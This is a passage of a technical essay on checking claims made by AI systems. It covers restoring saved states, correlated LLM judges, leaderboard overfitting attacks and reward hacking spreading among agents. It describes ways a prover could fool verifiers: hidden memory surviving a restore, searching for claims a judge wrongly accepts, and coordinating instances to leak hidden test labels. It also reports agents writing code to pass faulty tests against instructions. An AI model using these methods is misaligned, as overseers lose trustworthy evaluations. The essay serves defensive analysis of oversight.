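With *e* = 1/3 and *q* = 100, the error is 1 − (2/3)/100, or about 99.3%. The second prover's answers define a fixed function, which passes with probability at most 1/3. In the remaining cases, the first prover may be able to make the verifier accept by changing a single answer, and a random comparison misses that change 99 times out of 100. This gives the same total, 1/3 + 2/3 · 99/100. The verifier would need 165 sequential runs to reduce the error to 1/3.

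### What survives a restore

Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. In the colouring test, a single bit is enough. The prover records whether it has already answered a question, says "red" the first time and "blue" the second, and always passes. A clock can replace the stored bit if the prover knows when the verifier saved its state, because the elapsed time can show whether a question is the first or the second.

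For a language model that only reads and writes text, with fixed weights and no memory between calls, restoring an earlier state can be as simple as submitting a shorter transcript. An agent that uses tools also changes files, remote services and running programs. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five agent systems that support checkpoints, each on 347 tasks. In every run, they restored a saved state and looked for differences that could affect the task.

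| What the checkpoint saves | Runs | State outside the checkpoint came back different | Repeating a step gave a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent framework's own records | 694 | 90% | 73% |
| Mainly project files | 694 | 78% | 71% |
| The sandbox's files and memory | 347 | 0% | 50% |

These systems let agents recover from failures, and the study didn't use them for proofs. State outside the checkpoint can also come back older than the checkpoint, so that it contains no record of later questions. But the results show that saving an agent's conversation or project files usually isn't enough to restore everything its next steps depend on. Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 expressions in the saved states whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, the most common being "now" (222 occurrences).

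Different results after a restore can also hurt an honest prover. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents make different tool calls. A prover can't learn from new random bits what the verifier asked before the restore. But if an honest model samples the entries of its string again, they may contradict each other, and the verifier will then reject a true claim. The model can avoid this by storing the string before the verifier saves the model's state, or by using saved random bits.

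A sandbox that restores both files and memory comes closer to what the theorem requires. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does so in 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, the sandbox system in the last row of the table, took 425 milliseconds in their tests. A hundred restores would then take about 0.2 seconds with DeltaBox or 42 seconds with E2B, compared with at most 1.9 milliseconds for the verifier's own work in the digit experiment. Guan and colleagues don't include the work of restoring in their theorem, and for a large model each restore also requires copying its state.

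DeltaBox doesn't restore everything either. It doesn't roll back the operating-system kernel and network proxy that its branches share, or files outside the task's repository. The proxy keeps running during a restore and holds replies from the language model, which runs outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues designed this to keep connections alive, but a dishonest prover might use it to store information.

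Applied to agents, the condition excludes several ordinary features unless the verifier controls them.

| Feature | How it could carry information past a restore | What the verifier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that write to remote services | The agent stores a note or sends a message and reads it after the restore | Block writing, or restore the service as well |
| Files shared with other agents | Another agent keeps a copy and puts it back | Restore all the agents and files together |
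| Caches | A faster reply reveals that someone has already requested the same data | Clear or restore the cache, or hide the timing |
| Parallel copies | One copy tells another which question it received | Isolate the copies during the run |

The last row matters if the verifier saves time by starting many copies of the prover from one saved state instead of repeatedly restoring a single copy. The verifier then depends on the copies being isolated from each other, as in a multi-prover proof. The prover may also be able to store information in the oracle, for instance if the oracle is a website that the prover can edit.

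A verifier can check for hidden memory by restoring the prover to an earlier state and repeating a question. The prover with one stored bit would answer "red" and then "blue", revealing its memory. But a prover with more storage could save its earlier answers and repeat them, so passing this check doesn't prove that the prover has no memory.

A verifier that doubts that it has fully restored the prover's earlier state can fall back on the conversion to two provers and put one random question to a separate copy. The first prover may then remember everything, provided that the second is isolated from it and answers only that question. With 100 questions per run, however, the verifier has to accept the weak bound of 99.3% or repeat the test many times.

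### If the verifier doesn't control the machine

A customer who uses another company's model over the internet usually can't check what the company saves and restores. For robust computations with limited memory, Goldwasser and Kalai offer a method that needs no rewinding. The prover maintains a short proof and updates it after each step. The verifier checks the proof with a secret key that determines which oracle answers to examine. The prover can't tailor its lies to this sample because it doesn't know the key. In a rewindable proof, the prover can't do so because it has fixed its answers before the verifier chooses the sample. The method assumes that learning with errors is very hard, so it gives an argument rather than a proof.

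Goldwasser and Kalai guarantee soundness against a prover that has seen the public parameters. If the prover also learns the verifier's verdicts, a reused key carries the same risk as the private list of ledger entries, because rejections might reveal which answers the verifier examines.

Goldwasser and Kalai prove that making the check public isn't a general solution. If the public parameters are much shorter than the input, a verifier that uses no secret or random bits can't check all robust computations with far fewer oracle queries than the computation makes. This is true even for a simple majority vote. The limit doesn't apply if the oracle signs its answers, as the laboratory does in the zero-knowledge argument about a secret molecule. Anyone can then check the proof without querying the oracle, even for computations that aren't robust.

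## What changes when one AI system faces the same judge in many sessions?

An AI system can run thousands of instances of one model at once. The instances can share a plan, exchange messages and make their claims in any order. The usual definitions allow for this because they treat everything the attacker controls as one strategy. Coordination alone therefore does not invalidate any theorem proved for concurrent sessions. It removes the guarantee only for protocols that assume isolated provers. If the verifier uses fresh coins and has no secrets, the bound *s* · δ holds however closely the instances cooperate.

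The more important change is that an AI system often has to convince a judge, meaning a person or a trained model, instead of a fully specified verification algorithm. No theorem gives a judge's soundness error, and its operator usually knows only how often the judge was wrong on some sample of cases.

### A 1% error rate and a prover that searches

Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same claim and accepts 1% of randomly chosen false claims. Some false claims then pass every time, so the judge's soundness error is 1 and the bound *s* · δ guarantees nothing.

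Suppose a judge accepts 1% of random false claims. A prover that can run a private copy of the judge needs to try about 100 such claims, on average, to find one that passes. With 459 tries, its chance of finding one is 99%. If it submits only the false claims that passed in private, the real judge is wrong about every claim it receives, even though its error rate on random false claims hasn't changed.

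Without a private copy of the judge, the prover has to search in real sessions, where coordination helps. If 1,000 instances each submit a random false claim, the judge accepts about ten. Instances that can read the earlier verdicts find a passing claim within about 100 sessions on average, and can submit it again in the remaining 900.

The prover may be able to search for a judge's mistakes on a different model, because mistakes can carry over from one model to another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected 84 cases in which a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language model for applying a grading rubric, was confidently wrong. Language models judging the same cases gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from their general leanings.

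### Five verdicts from one judge

An operator might ask the judge five times and take the majority answer. This would probably catch fewer errors than asking five independent judges, because a claim that misleads a judge once is likely to mislead it again. If five independent judges each accepted 1% of false claims, a majority would accept about one false claim in 100,000.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to rate 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the data, the correlation between ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With correlation ρ, *N* ratings carry as much information as

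*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five ratings are thus worth between 1.06 and 1.67.

Their statistical model also gives the error of a vote. It assigns each claim its own probability of passing, drawn from a beta distribution. If false claims have an average passing probability of 1%, five verdicts give the following results.

| Correlation between verdicts | Majority accepts a false claim | All five accept it |
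|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.50 | 0.79% | 0.20% |
| 0.93 | 1.00% | 0.86% |

At the higher correlation, the four extra verdicts add almost nothing. Even five independent judges only lengthen the AI system's search for a claim that a majority accepts, to about 100,000 private tries.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Using several different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how far judges' errors coincide when they pick the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges.

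GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98.2% if their errors had been independent. Adding weaker models to a panel of frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three models alone.

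Training a second copy of the judge does little to make its errors independent of the first's. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds and found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

The risk from a prover that can search for claims that fool the judges depends on how often every judge fails on the same claim. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Someone free to choose the items would find one after about 20 tries. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many items are ambiguous,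 so some of these errors are disagreements with most people on a debatable question.

The same pattern appears with legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

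Using more accurate models as judges doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate ones are more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate judges make fewer mistakes, so the prover has to search longer to find one, but a mistake found in one judge is more likely to appear in another.

### When a dialogue counts as a proof

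A judge can have a soundness bound if its verdict depends only on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) states the conditions for such a bound when a person questions a language model about one fixed claim.

Each check needs two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

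*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by *q*′ after each passed check. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. The person accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, even if the model adapts its answers and the person adapts the questions.

For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, one of which might be that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. A schedule with a single conflict passes a correct check with probability 0.99. If the organiser gets up to one check in ten wrong, *q*′ is 0.991, and an error of 5% requires 332 passed checks, which few people would finish.

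Checking a matrix product is easier than computing it. The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Assuming a certain level of human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks accept a wrong product with probability at most 3.3% and a correct one with probability at least 91%. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort gives an error bound of 6.2%, because the person may make a mistake in the longer calculation.

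Both numbers must hold after every possible conversation and against every prover, including one that words accurate answers so confusingly that the person makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks does not support such a bound. They have not measured the human numbers.

Their theorems cover a single review. If the model may revise its claim after each rejection, every revision starts a new review. When each review has up to a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the bound on the total chance over 20 reviews is 100%. Keeping that total to 5% requires an error of at most 0.25% per review. In the matrix example, this takes nine checks instead of five, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to about 85% if the effort per check stays the same.

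When the verifier is a language model, even a single review has no soundness guarantee. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let one model question another in *Trust but Verify* and say that formal soundness doesn't carry over to such pairs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18 of 198 deliberately wrong answers when the prover had been told that its verifier was a smaller model. On harder questions without deliberate deception, it accepted 32% of false initial answers unchanged but only 25% of true ones.

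One version of the protocol by Sedoc and colleagues allows six attempts at a question and gives the prover a summary of its earlier failures. If each attempt by a deceptive prover had an independent 1 in 11 chance of success, the rate seen in the test with 198 answers, the prover would succeed at least once in six attempts about 44% of the time.

### A hidden test set is a reused secret

Operators also judge AI systems by their scores on questions with secret answers. Each score depends on those answers, so it leaks information about them, much as a client's verdicts leak its key in outsourced computation. On a leaderboard, competitors submit predictions for hidden labels and see how many are right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to attack leaderboards without any knowledge of the subject.

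1. The attacker submits many lists of random zeros and ones.
2. It keeps the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, it takes the majority vote of the lists it kept, and submits the result.

Suppose an attacker submits 400 random lists of guesses for 10,000 hidden labels. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The attacker keeps the lists that score above 50%, about 200 of them, which score 50.4% on average. These lists then vote on each label. For any one label, 100.8 of the 200 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the majority is right with probability 54.5%.

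The final submission therefore seems to beat guessing by 4.5 percentage points, or nine standard deviations, but it scores 50% on new labels. On the original labels, the best of the 400 random lists would reach only about 51.5%. Reversing the 200 rejected lists and including them in the vote would raise the submission's apparent score to 56.3%.

In general, the gain is proportional to √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* labels. Rounding the scores lightly doesn't prevent the attack, because it tolerates errors of up to 1/√*n* in each score, which is one percentage point here. The 400 lists don't depend on each other, so 400 instances can submit one each and pool the scores.

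AI agents have found such leaks without being told to look for them. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks with automatic feedback, one agent received the size of its error on each case. It treated these numbers as equations and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Heavy reuse is also common. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize competition had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

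Ordinary reuse of a test often does less damage than the attack. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a study that collected new test sets for established benchmarks. Scores dropped on the new questions, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. The people in both cases were mostly trying to solve the task, so these results are weak evidence about a system that searches for weaknesses in the test.

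### How many questions can a test set answer?

A simple defence is to use new labels for every submission. With 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, each score would be based on 25 labels and have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. There are better methods in adaptive data analysis, the study of how to reuse data when questions are adaptive, meaning each may depend on earlier answers. The table shows how many adaptive questions *n* examples can answer at a fixed accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms.

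| Method | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| New examples for each question | *n* |
| Any method without randomness | At most *n*, if the questioner has unlimited computing power |
| Random noise added to each answer | *n*² |
| The best known methods, without a limit on running time | Nearly exponential in *n* |

The result for noise comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which adapted techniques from privacy research. Noise hides how much any single example contributed, so the questioner can't tailor later questions to the sample. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that no efficient method without randomness can answer many more than *n*² questions, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

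With a reusable holdout, an analyst works freely with one part of the data and uses the held-back part only to confirm results. This allows more questions if the held-back part confirms most of the results. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) explains that the amount of held-back data needed grows with the square root of the number of corrections, but only with the logarithm of the number of checks.

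The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's proposed defence, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Few feedback histories are therefore possible, which limits what a competitor can learn. The error grows only with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*.

The guarantee is still loose for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 labels, 400 submissions and the best choice of margin, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that the published best score is within about 16 percentage points of its true value, at 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that reducing the error to one point would require a million labels. The Ladder may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In an experiment with 4,000 labels, it limited the gain from the random-list attack to about what chance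 alone would produce.

Other attacks get around the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker that changes one feature of its model at a time and notes which change made the score jump. A competitor can also open a new account for each submission. The Ladder then has no earlier score to compare it with, so it publishes every result. An AI system with many instances can do the same if the operator treats each instance as a separate competitor.

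*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested leaderboards that reveal only new records. Its attacks still inflated scores and produced false winners, and they worked better when the leaderboard showed results for separate tasks instead of one overall score.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Instances can also change each other's behaviour without following a common plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by writing code specifically for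 it.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. The next table shows how exposure to a cheat changed their behaviour.

| Situation | Cheated after exposure | Cheated without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in the team record, compared with only honest work | 94% | 4% |
| New problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
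| New problem, given to a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |
| Cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents, compared with none | 44% | 2% |

In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Every agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, but no verdicts. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

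Cheats could spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record also cheated, because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when they saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so most of these differences show the effect of seeing one. The comparison between network neighbours is weaker evidence because Vaid assigned behaviour only to the planted agents. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most experiments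 started from a planted cheat.

The experiments don't test deliberate coordination. Each agent worked on its own copy of a task, and none needed another's help to pass. They didn't divide up a search, agree on a false story or try to make their failures coincide. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated when the message was present and 54 when it wasn't.

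Even so, the results undermine estimates based on agents tested alone, though a true soundness bound would still hold. The 7% rate alone would suggest about one cheat in a team of 16. But once one accepted cheat appears in the record, the 94% rate implies about 14 more cheats among the other 15 agents.

### What an operator can do

An operator can start by measuring errors on the claims that the system submits, since the error rate on random claims is irrelevant when the prover searches for claims that the judge will wrongly accept. Suppose an expert re-examines each accepted claim with a probability of 5%, and the prover can't tell which ones. If 90 accepted claims are false, the chance that the expert examines none of them is about 1%.

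Final tests need fresh questions. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends evaluating competitors only on examples for which they have never received a score. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents that propose changes to themselves. The agent must freeze each proposed change before the operator draws a new sample, and all the proposed changes share one error budget.

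Sharing the error budget among 400 candidates only about doubles the number of examples each one needs. A standard bound requires 6,623 examples to measure one candidate's accuracy to within two percentage points with an error probability of 1%. If that 1% has to cover all 400 candidates together, each needs 14,112. But 400 separate samples add up to 5.6 million examples, so an operator may want to reserve fresh samples for the finalists.

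Delaying or coarsening the verdicts on intermediate tests lets a test set be reused much more. The guarantees below hold at 95% confidence for 10,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions.

| What the operator reveals | Largest gap between test score and true accuracy |
|---|---|
| All scores together, after the last submission | 2.2 points |
| Pass or fail after each submission, with the test set retired after the third pass | 3.2 points |
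| Every exact score immediately | No useful guarantee; random lists alone can gain 4.5 points |

With delayed scores, no submission can depend on the hidden labels, so the ordinary bound for 400 fixed submissions applies. In the pass-or-fail case, the verdicts before any submission include at most two passes, so there are about 10.7 million possible submissions over the whole series. The operator can apply the same bound to all of them at once. An operator who reveals more can use the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which likewise restricts the feedback and spreads one error budget over all the histories that could lead to an agent's promotion.

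The error budget has to cover every instance, account and revised claim that belongs to the same system. If the number of sessions isn't known in advance, the operator can give session *i* a share of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) of the total. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, but session 1,000 gets only about a millionth of it, so that session needs a much stricter check than the first. This works only if the operator knows the judge's soundness error and can make it small enough in each session.

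Giving each instance separate memory slows both the spread of cheating and a shared search for the judge's weaknesses. In Vaid's experiments, starting a fresh agent with only its predecessor's notes reduced the carry-over of cheating to new problems from 38 percentage points to 7. Shared files and verdicts can still connect the instances, just as data in outside storage can survive when a system is restored to a saved state. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this. Under the stricter rule proposed for acceptance, a system should mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warnings from honest agents should reach the team before then. Even with separate memory, the instances' errors aren't independent, because copies of one model share weaknesses from the start.

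Finally, the operator has to check the combined result, because claims that are each true may not fit together, as with the two colourings of three points. If ten instances each plan one room of a conference, they may schedule a speaker in two rooms at once even though no single room's plan has a conflict. The judge should therefore wait until the instances have committed to all ten plans, then draw its random checks from the requirements for the whole schedule.
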